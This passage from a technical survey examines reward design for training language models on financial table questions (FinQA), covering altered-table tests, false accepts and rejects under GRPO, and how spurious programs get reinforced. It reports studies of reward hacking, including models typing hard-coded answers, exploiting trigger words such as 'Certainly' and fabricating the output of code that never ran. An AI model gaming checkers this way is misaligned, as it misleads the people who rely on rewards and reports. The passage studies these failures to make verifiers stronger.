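V-tableR1's gains are larger. Its question-answering average includes FinQA, which was used in training, and TAT-QA, which was not, but Jiang and colleagues don't report the critic's effect on each. On FinQA, the full reinforcement learning method raised the 2-billion-parameter model from 15.30% to 24.49%. The critic probably accounts for less than half of that gain, since removing it lowered the average by only 1.70 of the 7.55 points that reinforcement learning had added.

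All these rewards need reference cells or a trained judge. FinQA's annotations don't identify individual cells, and language models can supply them only imperfectly. *MERIT* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write solutions given the gold answer and GPT-5.5 to check them, and 1,660 of 2,000 solutions for TAT-QA passed. Lei and colleagues sampled five solutions per question and took cells from those with the right answer, which gave usable evidence for 71.17% of the examples. A solution that reached the right answer from the wrong row could add the wrong cells to the reference set.

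Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards*, avoid reference cells altogether. Their system, RE-TAB, answers a question by filtering and reshaping the table in steps, and it scores each intermediate table $T$ against the question $Q$:

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(Q, \mathrm{Enc}(T))}{|\mathrm{Enc}(T)|}$$

$\mathrm{Enc}(T)$ writes the table as text in the form "header is value". LCS is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the question and this text. The score is high when the remaining table is short and contains the question's words.

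Word overlap with the question is a weak guide to the right figure. In the debt question, "Long-term Debt is 3,794" and "Long-term Debt is 4,289" share the same two words with the question, so the 2017 and 2015 figures get the same score. The $4.7 billion is in the text, which the reward doesn't cover.

Kwok and colleagues used the score as a GRPO reward for Qwen3-8B on three general table datasets, none of them financial. Average accuracy was 31.64% for the original model, 50.69% when they used the score only to guide the model's steps and choose among several attempts, and 59.03% after GRPO. On one dataset, where training ran for half as many steps, accuracy was lower after GRPO than with guidance alone. They did not compare against training with an ordinary answer reward, so the gain can't be credited to the table-state reward in particular.

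### Right figures in the wrong calculation

A program can take every operand from the right place and still combine them incorrectly. One FinQA question asks how much of a company's credit lines it had drawn at the end of 2016. The gold program is `subtract(746, 554)`, but FinQANet generated `multiply(554, const_1000000)`. The operand check flags neither operand, because 554 is in the supporting facts and the constant is on the list. The execution reward would penalize the program here because its result is wrong.

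It can't do so when the result is right. Another question asks whether the value of a company's stock awards exceeded a $3.3 million expense. The table gives 607 thousand shares at $18.13 each. The gold program converts both amounts to dollars before comparing them. It multiplies 607 by 18.13 and the result by `const_1000`, multiplies 3.3 by `const_1000000`, and uses `greater` to test whether the first amount is larger.

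A model that ignored the units could write `multiply(607, 18.13), greater(#0, 3.3)`. This compares 11,005 with 3.3 and returns yes, the correct answer. All three operands come from the right row and sentence, so the program would earn the execution reward and pass the source check at every strength. If the expense had been $20 million, the answer would be no, but the program would still return yes.

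Even a gold program can misuse a figure that comes from the source. For American Water Works, the annotator added the increase and the reduction in tax positions, then added 157 for interest and penalties. According to the report, 157 was the balance at the end of 2014, down from 242 a year earlier, so it arguably doesn't belong in a sum of changes.

One remedy is to check the formula as well. *VeriFin* looks for an authorized equation for the requested quantity and records its source along with the operands. *FinGround* (2026) has a library of 47 financial formulas. It identifies the formula an answer implies, takes the operands from table cells and recalculates the result, allowing a difference of up to 0.5%. In a trial with analysts on 1,847 queries, it missed 27 false claims, or 3.8%. Just over half of those involved calculations whose operands were not in the passages it had retrieved.

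Formula libraries suit standard ratios and growth rates. They are less useful when the annotator had to build the calculation from the question's wording, as in a question about what Kellogg's profit would be if it kept growing at the same pace. Rerunning the program with different table values can expose some of these mistakes without a list of formulas.

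## Testing a program on altered tables

A spurious program gives the right answer because of a coincidence in the table, so changing the figures will usually expose it. The altered-table test has four steps.

1. Change some of the values in the table but keep the question.
2. Run the gold program on the altered table to get the new right answer.
3. Run the model's program on the same altered table.
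4. Compare the two results.

The test reruns the model's existing program on the altered table, without showing the model that table. For the question about the $42 shares, setting the 2010 price to $45 changes the gold program's result. The program that ignores the price still returns its old result, so it fails.

A developer can use the test as a stricter execution reward. Let $p$ be the model's program, $g$ the gold program, $T_0$ the original table and $T_1, \dots, T_K$ the altered ones. The reward is

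$$R = \prod_{k=0}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{run}(p, T_k) = \mathrm{run}(g, T_k)\big]$$

which is 1 only if the results match on every table.

The test compares the results of the two programs, so how they are written doesn't matter. This avoids some but not all of the errors in program accuracy.

| Model's program | Derivation | Program accuracy | Altered tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share count, for the change in total value | spurious | accept | reject |
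| The 2009 share price used for 2010, both $42 | wrong year | accept | reject, if the program names its cells |
| Entergy's growth as `divide(959.2, 991.1), subtract(#0, const_1)` | valid | reject | accept |
| Entergy's growth from the four listed causes of change | valid | reject | accept only if the altered figures still add up |
| Citigroup's loan growth, correctly calculated | valid | reject | reject, because the gold program is wrong |

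### Linking operands to cells

A program can use the altered table's values only if its operands refer to cells. Spreadsheet formulas and Python lookups by label do this, and FinQA's table operations refer to a row by name. FinQA's other operations usually contain plain numbers, so `subtract(713, 762)` returns −49 on any table. To test such a program, software has to find 713 and 762 in the original table and replace them with references to those cells.

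When two cells hold the same number, a program that uses the number doesn't show which cell it came from. If the price was 42 in both years, the 42 in `multiply(713, 42)` could be either year's price. A developer could accept the program if either reading passes, but this would also pass a model that used the wrong year. Requiring the model to name its cells is stricter and simpler. The software also has to track numbers in the text.

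A bare number can't be tested on altered tables because there is no calculation to repeat. A program that only returns a hard-coded answer can run, but it returns the same number for every table, so it fails when the right answer changes.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes be converted into a program. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that does this, then changes the numbers in the question and asks the model the new question. It compares the model's new answer with the program's result on the new numbers. This needs no gold answer, but it produced a verdict on only 847 of 1,319 test questions. A mismatch may also just mean that the model got the second question wrong.

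### A stock index that starts at 100

In the earlier FinQA question about the five-year return on Citigroup's shares, whether an altered table exposes a wrong program depends on which value changes. The stock index starts at 100 and ends at 193.5, so the return is (193.5 − 100)/100 = 0.935. A program that only subtracts the starting value outputs 93.5, and a lenient percentage rule that ignores a factor of 100 accepts it.

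If the starting value is 108.5 instead, the right answer is 85/108.5 = 0.783. The subtraction gives 85, which is wrong even when read as a percentage.

| Calculation | Result, start at 100 | Result, start at 108.5 | Verdict on the altered table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (end − start) ÷ start | 0.935 | 0.783 | accept |
| end − start | 93.5 | 85 | reject |
| (end − start) ÷ 100 | 0.935 | 0.85 | reject |
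| 0.935 typed in | 0.935 | 0.935 | reject |

Changing only the final value wouldn't expose the error. If the index ends at 210, the right answer is 1.10 and the subtraction gives 110, which the lenient rule accepts again.

In the version of the gold program that Chu and colleagues print, both 100s are the constant `const_100`, so the program would still return 0.935 after the starting value changed, and the test would use the wrong target. Someone has to replace both constants with the starting cell first. Software can't safely do this because `const_100` is often a real percentage conversion. The gold program could also be read as the calculation in the third row, a subtraction followed by a conversion from a percentage to a fraction.

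Subtracting is also defensible, because companies often set this kind of index to 100 at the start, and the difference then equals the percentage return over the whole period. It gives the wrong answer only if the question starts from a later year, when the index might be 108.5. A test with a different starting value is fair if the goal is to teach a general method for calculating returns, but it rejects a shortcut that gives the correct whole-period return on every table that starts at 100.

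### Fictitious tables and distilled test suites

Pasupat and Liang used altered tables in 2016 to remove spurious programs from training data. They had no gold programs for most questions, so people had to answer each question again on the altered tables. Their software made each altered table by filling every column with values drawn from the same column in the original. It kept sorted columns sorted and kept any entry the question mentioned.

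The right answer to the question about the athlete's last first-place finish was Thailand on the original table and China on one fictitious table. The spurious program that relied on the longest time returned Germany.

The researchers generated 30 tables per question and had people answer the question on the five that best divided the candidate programs into groups with different results. When the researchers used the results of their own hand-written programs as the right answers, five tables eliminated 98.3% of the spurious programs. Crowd workers' answers were less reliable, eliminating every candidate program, including the correct ones, on 11.3% of questions and 92.1% of the spurious programs on the rest. Allowing a program one disagreement reduced the share of questions left with no programs to 3%, but eliminated only 78% of the spurious programs.

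Running a gold program on an altered table gives the correct answer, so people don't have to write a new one. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used gold database queries to score systems that write SQL. They first made slightly wrong versions of each gold query, about 94 on average, by changing a number or a comparison, swapping a column or dropping a clause. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept a database only if it exposed a wrong version that the ones already kept had missed. This left an average of 42 databases per query, which together exposed more than 99% of the wrong versions.

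Across 21 systems, an average of 6.5% of the generated queries matched the gold result on the original database but failed the test suite, rising to 11.0% for the hardest questions. Zhong and colleagues also read 100 queries that the suite had accepted but a stricter comparison of the query text had rejected, and found that all 100 were equivalent to the gold query.

Testing FinQA's programs should take far fewer than 42 tables. On the share question, the gold program and the spurious one agree only if the two prices are equal or the count is zero. If software draws each price at random from 1,000 values, the prices will match once in 1,000 draws on average. More generally, two formulas that use the four basic operations and aren't equivalent agree only for special combinations of values, so one randomly altered table will nearly always distinguish them if the tolerance is tight.

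Yes/no questions need more tables, and the tables must be chosen more carefully. In the earlier comparison of stock awards with a $3.3 million expense, the program that ignores the units gives the wrong answer only when the expense exceeds the awards' value of about $11.0 million, so raising or lowering every figure by 10% would not expose the mistake.

### Rerunning the program or asking again

Researchers more often use altered numbers to test a model than to test a program the model wrote. In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write a Python program for each of 3,000 mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH. They kept the 1,389 questions whose programs returned the gold answer. GPT-4o then proposed five new sets of numbers for each question and rewrote the question to fit each set. They ran the program on the new numbers to get the new answers.

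On new versions of the questions, GPT-4o's accuracy with written reasoning fell from 93.73% to 75.68% on GSM8K and from 84.34% to 50.76% on MATH. It solved all five new versions for only 58.80% of the GSM8K questions it had originally answered correctly.

These drops don't measure how often the original answers came from spurious derivations. The model had to solve each new question from scratch, so it could have reasoned correctly the first time and made an arithmetic slip on the new question. Some of the new questions were also faulty. When people checked 100 cases from each dataset, they found errors in 8 from GSM8K and 17 from MATH, mostly because a quantity that had to be positive became negative or because the program didn't capture the right reasoning.

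Rerunning a saved program avoids the first problem. *SpreadsheetBench* (2024) tests models on spreadsheet tasks this way. The model writes one solution, and the benchmark runs it on several spreadsheets with the same structure but different values.

In *When Knowledge Changes*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) altered the documents that question-answering systems search, then asked the model again. They used five datasets, four of them financial. If a fact changed, the answer should change too, and if only irrelevant material changed, it should stay the same. The systems failed 4.9% to 10.2% of the tests, depending on the dataset. A failure could come from the search or from the model, so these rates are weak evidence about calculations in particular.

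In *V-FiLLM*, Larsen, Laurent and colleagues (2026) generated financial tables and questions together, so they knew which cells each answer depended on. They altered only the other cells, for example by replacing digits with similar-looking letters. The correct answers stayed the same, but accuracy fell by up to 47 percentage points.

The same kind of change could test a saved program without a gold program, if someone has recorded which cells the right calculation uses. In the TAT-QA question about basic earnings per share, a program that used the diluted figures also got 0.06. If diluted earnings for 2019 changed from 0.52 to 0.50, that program would return 0.04, while the right answer would still be 0.06. This test wouldn't detect the program that leaves out the share price, because the right calculation uses the share prices.

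### Altered data as a training reward

No published training run on FinQA appears to use altered tables in its reward. The closest experiment is on database queries. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) describes a model that was asked to count the customers who bought groceries in 2025 but counted orders instead. Every customer in the original database had placed one order, so both counts were 10. On an altered copy, the correct count was 12, but the model's query returned 15.

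Before training, the researchers measured which queries a reward would accept. They used invented retail databases and usually two altered copies of each, which the model couldn't see. The table shows the percentage of queries that earned the full reward.

| Type of query | Number | Original database only | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic mistakes | 1,814 | 29.5 | 16.8 |
| Deliberate tricks, such as typed-in answers | 2,839 | 54.1 | 1.9 |
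| Correct | 2,847 | 100 | 100 |

Testing on altered copies caught all 1,302 typed-in answers. It was less effective against honest mistakes, because a randomly chosen change often didn't affect the data that would reveal the mistake. When the researchers chose copies knowing which mistakes to look for, only 1.5% of the mistaken queries still earned the full reward. A developer can't know every mistake in advance, so the 16.8% measured with randomly chosen changes is more realistic.

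Rai and colleagues then trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either the ordinary execution reward or one that gave partial credit based on the share of altered copies matched. They counted a query as correct only if it was right on the original database and four new ones. Accuracy was 9.4% before training, 11.7% after training with the ordinary reward and 8.4% after training with altered copies.

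These results do not establish that altered data made the model worse. Across three random seeds, the differences were −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points. On Spider, a public set of database questions, the altered-data version scored slightly higher, at 29.3% against 27.8%, though again one seed gave the opposite result. The two rewards also disagreed on only about 5% to 7% of the model's attempts, so there was little for the stricter one to correct.

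The check can matter more when a shortcut is easy to learn. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) study puzzles in which a model must find the rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains. A model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. This kind of cheating grew during training when the checker tested only the listed trains, but stayed near zero when the checker renamed the trains before testing the rule.

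FinQA may be closer to the database case. Only 3.9% of the 2021 model's right answers came from programs that didn't match the gold program, and some of those programs were valid. If a current model has a similar rate, testing on altered tables would change few of its rewards, except where it has learned to type answers directly into its programs.

### Changing the headers instead of the values

A researcher can also change a table's row names to test whether the model depended on particular words. If "revenue" becomes "burger" in both the table and the question, the right calculation is the same, and a saved program needs only the new name. The test therefore requires asking the model again with the renamed table and question.

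Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning*, found that ordinary fine-tuning can make a model depend on the wording of table headers. They generated 100,000 questions from company filings and trained one model on tables with normal headers. It scored 99.54% on similar tables but 83.21% when arbitrary words replaced the headers. A model trained with replaced headers scored above 99% on both kinds of table.

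The full method, TaNOS, combines this generated data and its hidden headers with operation sketches. A sketch gives the form of a calculation without identifying the exact cells. For Entergy's growth rate, the sketch would be something like (net revenue − net revenue) ÷ net revenue, and the model would only have to choose the years. After training on the generated data, the model is fine-tuned on FinQA with its normal headers.

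The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 780 FinQA questions answerable from the table alone. The results table gives execution accuracy after training on all available FinQA examples.

| Training | Sketch provided in the test | No sketch in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 73.97 | 72.18 |
| TaNOS | 85.38 | 41.03 |

The 85.38% result is impressive only if a sketch is available. In these tests the sketches came from the dataset's annotations, so the model received part of the gold calculation. Cho and colleagues argue that users often know what calculation they want. That is plausible when a user wants a simple growth rate, but less plausible when they are asking because they don't know the formula.

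Sketches also account for most of the improvement. With a tenth of the FinQA training data and a sketch in every test question, program accuracy was 62.82% for ordinary fine-tuning, 74.49% when training also included sketches, and 77.44% for the full method. The generated questions and hidden headers together added about three points. A program counted as correct only if its text matched the gold program exactly, which is stricter than FinQA's own definition.

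To test transfer, the researchers replaced FinQA's financial headers with terms from mechanical engineering, biology, law and science. They trained a model on each version and tested it on its own headers and on the others. These are the average program accuracies over the four training versions.

| Training, with a tenth of the data | Same headers | Other headers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.4 | 28.9 |
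| With generated data and hidden headers, no sketches | 43.3 | 35.2 |
| With sketches only | 66.9 | 65.5 |
| TaNOS | 67.8 | 67.5 |

Hidden headers reduced the loss from about 12 points to 8, and sketches nearly removed it. Some of the stability with sketches comes from help during the test, because a model that receives the operations and row names has less to work out from unfamiliar words.

The same pattern appears on different kinds of tables. After training on FinQA, the ordinary model scored 43.74% on MultiHiertt, a dataset of reports with several nested tables, while TaNOS with sketches scored 70.01%. On 122 biology questions written by experts, ordinary fine-tuning on financial data scored 62.30% and TaNOS 70.26%. The version trained without sketches scored 59.84%, three fewer correct answers than ordinary fine-tuning. Hiding header words helps correct for memorized vocabulary, but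 there is little evidence that it teaches a model to calculate with new kinds of tables.

### Faulty gold programs and impossible accounts

The altered-table test relies more on the gold program than an ordinary execution reward does. With only the original table, a developer can use the annotator's written answer and ignore a faulty program. That works for the Citigroup loan question, where the written answer was correct, but once the loan figures change, only the faulty program can supply a new answer.

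A simple precaution is to check that every gold program returns the written answer on the original table. *TabularMath* (2026), which varies the numbers in problems to make new data, includes such a check. The check would flag the Citigroup program, but it would miss the index program with its two constants and any gold program whose mistake also appears in the written answer, so someone still has to read the programs.

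Altering a table can also make its figures inconsistent. If the software changes only Entergy's 2008 revenue, a program that adds the four causes of change no longer gives the same answer as the gold program, so the test rejects a valid method. Pasupat and Liang had the same problem with tables in which people died before they were born. Zhong and colleagues warn that in random sports databases, the team with the higher score may not have won.

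The remedy is to change the independent figures and recalculate the totals. Larsen and colleagues could build such relationships into their tables because they generated the tables themselves. For a real report, someone has to decide which relationships must hold. The amounts attributed to each cause of a revenue change always add up to the total change, but two share prices are equal only by coincidence. If the software preserved both relationships, the spurious share calculation would pass the test along with the valid Entergy method.

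Extra tests may therefore cause false rejects even when they seem reasonable. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a comparison of code tests in which the original tests accepted 15.30% of the samples that an extended set rejected. Only about half of those accepted samples turned out to be wrong on inspection. The database experiment had no false rejects among 2,847 correct queries, but its designers had themselves written the rules of the databases.

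Each altered table requires another run of the program. Running the gold queries on the full SQL test suite took 75.3 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. In training, the small altered copies used by Rai and colleagues added only about a millisecond of processor time per attempt. A GRPO group on FinQA with 16 attempts, each run on the original table and five altered ones, would need 96 program runs per question, but most of those programs have only one or two steps. Linking the operands to cells and keeping the accounts consistent would take much more work than running the programs.

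## How false accepts and false rejects change what is learned

GRPO compares each program's reward with the others in its group, so wrongly accepting or rejecting one program also changes the training signal for the rest.

### Eight programs for one question

The earlier question was whether stock awards of 607 thousand shares at $18.13 each were worth more than a $3.3 million expense. The gold program compares the two amounts in dollars and returns yes. In a hypothetical sample, a model writes three valid programs, two spurious ones and three wrong ones. The table shows the advantage each program gets under an execution reward, under a reference-program reward that uses FinQA's program accuracy test, and under an execution reward with the weakest operand source check, which accepts any number on the page.

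| Program | Derivation | Execution | Reference program | Execution + source check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold program | valid | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Gold program with 607 and 18.13 swapped | valid | +0.77 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| `multiply(607, 18.13), divide(#0, const_1000), greater(#1, 3.3)` | valid | +0.77 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| `multiply(607, 18.13), greater(#0, 3.3)` | spurious, ignores units | +0.77 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
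| `greater(20, 3.3)` | spurious, invents the 20 | +0.77 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| `multiply(607, 18.13), divide(#0, const_1000000), greater(#1, 3.3)` | wrong | −1.29 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| `multiply(607, 18.13), greater(3.3, #0)` | wrong | −1.29 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| `subtract(607, 3.3)` | wrong | −1.29 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

Under the execution reward, five programs pass. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the normalized reward is +0.77 for a pass and −1.29 for a failure. Spurious programs receive two-fifths of the positive normalized reward.

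The reference-program reward rejects both spurious programs, but it also makes the model less likely to write the valid program that works in millions instead of dollars, because FinQA's test ignores the values of constants.

The source check rejects the program with the invented 20 and accepts all three valid programs. However, the program that ignores units gets +1.00, more than it got without the check, because fewer programs pass. An incomplete check can therefore reinforce the mistakes it misses. Rerunning the programs with the expense raised to $15 million would catch both of these faulty programs, giving the valid programs +1.29 and the other five −0.77.

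A reference-program reward would do worse on the question about the $42 shares. FinQA's test accepts the spurious program there and rejects a valid alternative, so training would reinforce the spurious program and discourage the valid one.

GRPO gives each program a single advantage, so it also lowers the probability of the correct multiplication at the start of two of the wrong programs. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) restarted two 30-billion-parameter models from the first 90% of their reasoning on mathematics problems. Some restarts from correct solutions failed and some from incorrect solutions succeeded, so the final answer was an unreliable guide to the quality of the earlier reasoning.

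### Errors that strike at random

Most theory about imperfect rewards assumes that the checker errs at random. It accepts an unsound attempt with probability $a$ and rejects a sound one with probability $b$, whatever the attempt looks like. If $r^*$ is 1 for a sound attempt and 0 for an unsound one, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r^*$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $a$. The errors still shrink the difference in expected reward between correct and incorrect attempts by the factor $1 - a - b$. With 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects, the factor is 0.7. This factor is the same quantity as $\alpha - \beta$ in Wen and colleagues' argument that rewarding right answers favors sound reasoning.

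El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the factor is exact for Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, the signal shrinks by

$$(1 - a - b)\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of error-free rewards and $\tilde\sigma$ that of the actual ones. With the same error rates, a question on which half the attempts are sound keeps about 70% of its signal. If only 5% are sound, it keeps about 45%, because random false accepts add a lot of variation to rewards that would otherwise nearly all be zero. Hard questions therefore suffer more.

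In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the factor by randomly flipping rewards while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to write Python. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False accepts | False rejects | $1 - a - b$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
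| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The model improved when the factor was positive, barely changed at zero, and lost almost all its ability when the factor turned slightly negative. At the same factor, false accepts did more harm than false rejects. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that a positive factor only slows learning and that noisy runs eventually catch up, but 1,410 training steps were too few to test this. The prediction also assumes no penalty for drifting from the reference model; with that penalty, both their analysis and El Mansouri and colleagues' predict lower final accuracy.

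Experiments differ in how well training tolerates verifier errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on short Python problems scored within one point of its result with an error-free verifier at error rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. El Mansouri and colleagues found larger losses on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, whose score fell from 74.3% to 69.4% with 10% false accepts and 20% false rejects, and to 48.4% with 40% false accepts and 50% false rejects. *Checking the Checkers* attributes part of such losses to the training setup, which left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update.

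Plesner and colleagues' main test was also mild, because it reversed the rewards of a whole group of attempts at once. At an error rate of 20%, four groups in five still move the model in the right direction and one moves it in exactly the wrong direction, so the training signal still points the right way on average. At a 10% error rate, flipping the rewards of individual attempts lowered the final score from 0.884 to 0.863, while flipping whole groups lowered it only to 0.883.

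### Errors that attach to a strategy

The random-error model doesn't describe the eight programs well. An execution reward accepts `multiply(607, 18.13), greater(#0, 3.3)` every time the model writes it, so sampling this question more often won't average out the error.

The reward accepts two of the five unsound programs and rejects no valid ones, so $a = 0.4$, $b = 0$ and the factor is 0.6. As the theory predicts, the valid programs have a higher average (+0.77) than the unsound ones (−0.46). But the unsound average combines three programs that training suppresses with two that it reinforces as strongly as the gold program. As the wrong programs disappear, spurious ones make up more of the remaining unsound programs, so the false-accept rate rises towards 1 and the factor falls towards zero. Once every program in the group passes, training on this question stops, and the model still uses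 the spurious programs.

Rad and colleagues' theory suggests that things could get worse before that point. It predicts that the most common of several correct strategies gradually displaces the others, because it appears in more samples and so is reinforced more often. A spurious program that always passes counts as correct in this calculation. If it started at 25% and the valid method came in three forms at 20% each, the spurious program could displace all three, even though they started with a combined 60%. This example is pessimistic because, in a real model, the valid forms share many of their tokens, so reinforcing one would probably make the others more likely too.

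El Mansouri and colleagues' method for correcting noisy rewards estimates $a$ and $b$ and uses them to adjust the rewards. It wouldn't help, because every accepted program gets the same adjusted reward, whether valid or spurious.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random checker errors with consistent ones, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because they knew the right answers, they could introduce specific errors into the checker and still track the model's true accuracy.

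| Error planted in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false accepts or false rejects | slower learning, mostly similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | slower learning |
| Rejects correct answers written in English | much slower learning |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | levels off too low |
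| Accepts any answer containing "python" | collapses |

*Checking the Checkers* reports final accuracies of 85.6% with an error-free checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The two words had different effects because the model mostly went on to add the numbers correctly when it used "Certainly", but when it used "python" it wrote code-like text and made up the output, since nothing ran the code. An execution reward would have prevented that particular failure by running the code.

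Egashira and colleagues explain the results by how often the model shows the rewarded behavior before training and how strongly that behavior correlates with correct answers. Common behaviors that correlated with wrong answers caused collapse, while common ones that correlated with correct answers caused accuracy to level off. Rare behaviors that correlated with wrong answers disappeared. The checker's initial error rate alone was a poor predictor of the outcome. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer was worse than accepting them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start.

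The near-miss result is relevant to numeric tolerances. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so more exact answers earned little extra reward. The experiment used tolerances of 10% and 100%, though, far wider than the 1% common in financial checkers.

### What models learn from false rejects

A model usually learns to avoid whatever triggers a consistent false reject. When Egashira and colleagues' checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. Similarly, a model trained with a reference-program reward would learn to write programs the way FinQA's annotators did. This reduces accuracy only slightly if the model can easily switch to their notation, but the model loses methods that might be useful on other questions.

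False rejects can also waste attempts that the model could have learned from. *Checking the Checkers* describes a mathematics experiment in which training ended at 51.8% with an ordinary rule-based checker and at 54.5% when a small model recovered correct answers that the checker had rejected.

Wrong gold answers are worse, because changing the notation doesn't help. The survey reports an experiment that replaced correct answers with a model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered scores on five mathematics tests by an average of 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8. Tang and colleagues corrected about 7% of the answers they checked in the Python version of FinQA, so a loss of around a point seems possible there if annotators' mistakes resemble models' mistakes.

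### False accepts in real checkers

Planted errors can be unusually easy to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) instead studied errors already present in MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them every time. The experiment therefore resembles FinQA more closely than experiments with planted errors do, because a spurious program in FinQA also passes on the same question every time.

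Zhang trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems with the original tests, and another copy with a different set of about 105 tests per problem. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the two versions scored within 0.20 points of each other on new problems. The statistical upper bound on the loss in score was 0.75 points.

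Zhang audited 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger test set and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong and therefore false accepts. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, unclear conventions or time limits. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program had failed the larger set, so training reinforced only suspect programs.

Yet the share of false accepts among rewarded programs didn't grow, even when Zhang continued training to 800 steps. The untrained model was already making the same mistakes, and training seems to have neither removed them nor taught the model to seek them out. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. Larger models or longer training could behave differently.

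Sampling 16 programs per problem before training also predicted fairly well which problems would produce false accepts, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could sample programs for each FinQA question, keep those that pass, and run them on altered tables. Stricter checks would matter most for questions where many of these programs fail.

Flawed reasoning can persist in mathematics too. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to check solutions with right answers from three models, and it found flaws in 20% to 40% of them. When they trained one of the models on final answers, its accuracy rose but the flawed share stayed near 30%. Treating flawed solutions as wrong slowed the early gains but led to higher accuracy later. The early slowdown suggests that flawed solutions with right answers are still useful to a model that can't yet find sound ones.

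Ding and colleagues therefore give such solutions an intermediate reward: 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed one with the right answer, and −1 for a wrong answer. In the group of eight programs, the valid programs then get an advantage of +1.15, the spurious ones 0, and the wrong ones −1.15. The spurious programs would get a positive advantage if most of the group were wrong and a negative one if most were valid. As the model improves, the reward therefore goes from encouraging spurious programs to discouraging them, provided something can identify them.

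### When a spurious strategy can win

To be learned, a spurious strategy must appear early and often, as in Guu and colleagues' experiments, so it is usually easier to find than the valid method. It must also produce accepted answers on many different questions, or training will make it less likely when it fails.

The second condition can be stated more exactly. For one type of question, let $c$ be the share of questions on which the spurious strategy passes, and $h$ the share of attempts at the valid method that pass. Training roughly favors the spurious strategy when $c > h$. If a model carries out a four-step calculation correctly 70% of the time and the spurious strategy passes on 80% of the questions, training favors the spurious strategy. Once the model gets the full calculation right 90% of the time, training favors the valid method, but that method can recover only if the model still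 tries it. False rejects that fall mainly on the valid method help the spurious strategy by lowering $h$.

The table applies both conditions to mistakes from earlier sections. The third column is a rough judgment because nobody has counted these cases in FinQA.

| Strategy | When it passes | How often that happens | Easier than the valid method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the share price | the price hasn't changed | rarely | yes |
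| Ignore units in a yes/no question | the larger-looking number really is larger | perhaps half the time | yes |
| Divide growth by the later year's figure | the checker accepts errors of 0.01 and the change is under about 10% | often for large companies | no |
| Type in the answer | the model's own arithmetic is right | nearly always for strong models | sometimes |

A model is unlikely to learn to leave out the share price in general. Suppose 60 of FinQA's 6,251 training questions ask about a change in total value, and the price is constant in three of them. Leaving out the price would earn the reward on those three questions and fail on the other 57. A model might learn to leave out the price only when it is constant, but then its answers would still be correct.

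Ignoring units is more likely to spread in a dataset with many yes/no questions, but FinQA has few. Using the wrong denominator is unlikely to spread even under a loose tolerance, because the correct formula is just as short and a language model is already much more likely to produce it. Typing in the answer is the most likely to spread because it can pass on almost any question, though a source check catches most cases.

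Most of FinQA's coincidences probably don't repeat often enough for a model to learn a bad method from them, and its programs are too short to allow many shortcuts. The 2021 model's 3.9% rate of mismatched programs suggests that, for a model that can already do basic finance, perhaps a few percent of rewarded programs are spurious. Zhang's experiment had a larger share of wrong programs, but the loss on new problems was less than a point.

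A similar loss on FinQA would be hard to see in published results, because most papers report only final-answer accuracy. A model could use more spurious programs without lowering that accuracy.

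## Program rewards compared in the VLSP 2025 competition

Le and colleagues organized a competition for the 2025 workshop on Vietnamese Language and Speech Processing (VLSP). They published both execution accuracy and program accuracy for every entry and ranked the teams by program accuracy. Three of the four teams they describe trained with GRPO, each with a different reward, and the fourth didn't train its model.

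### The questions and their gold programs

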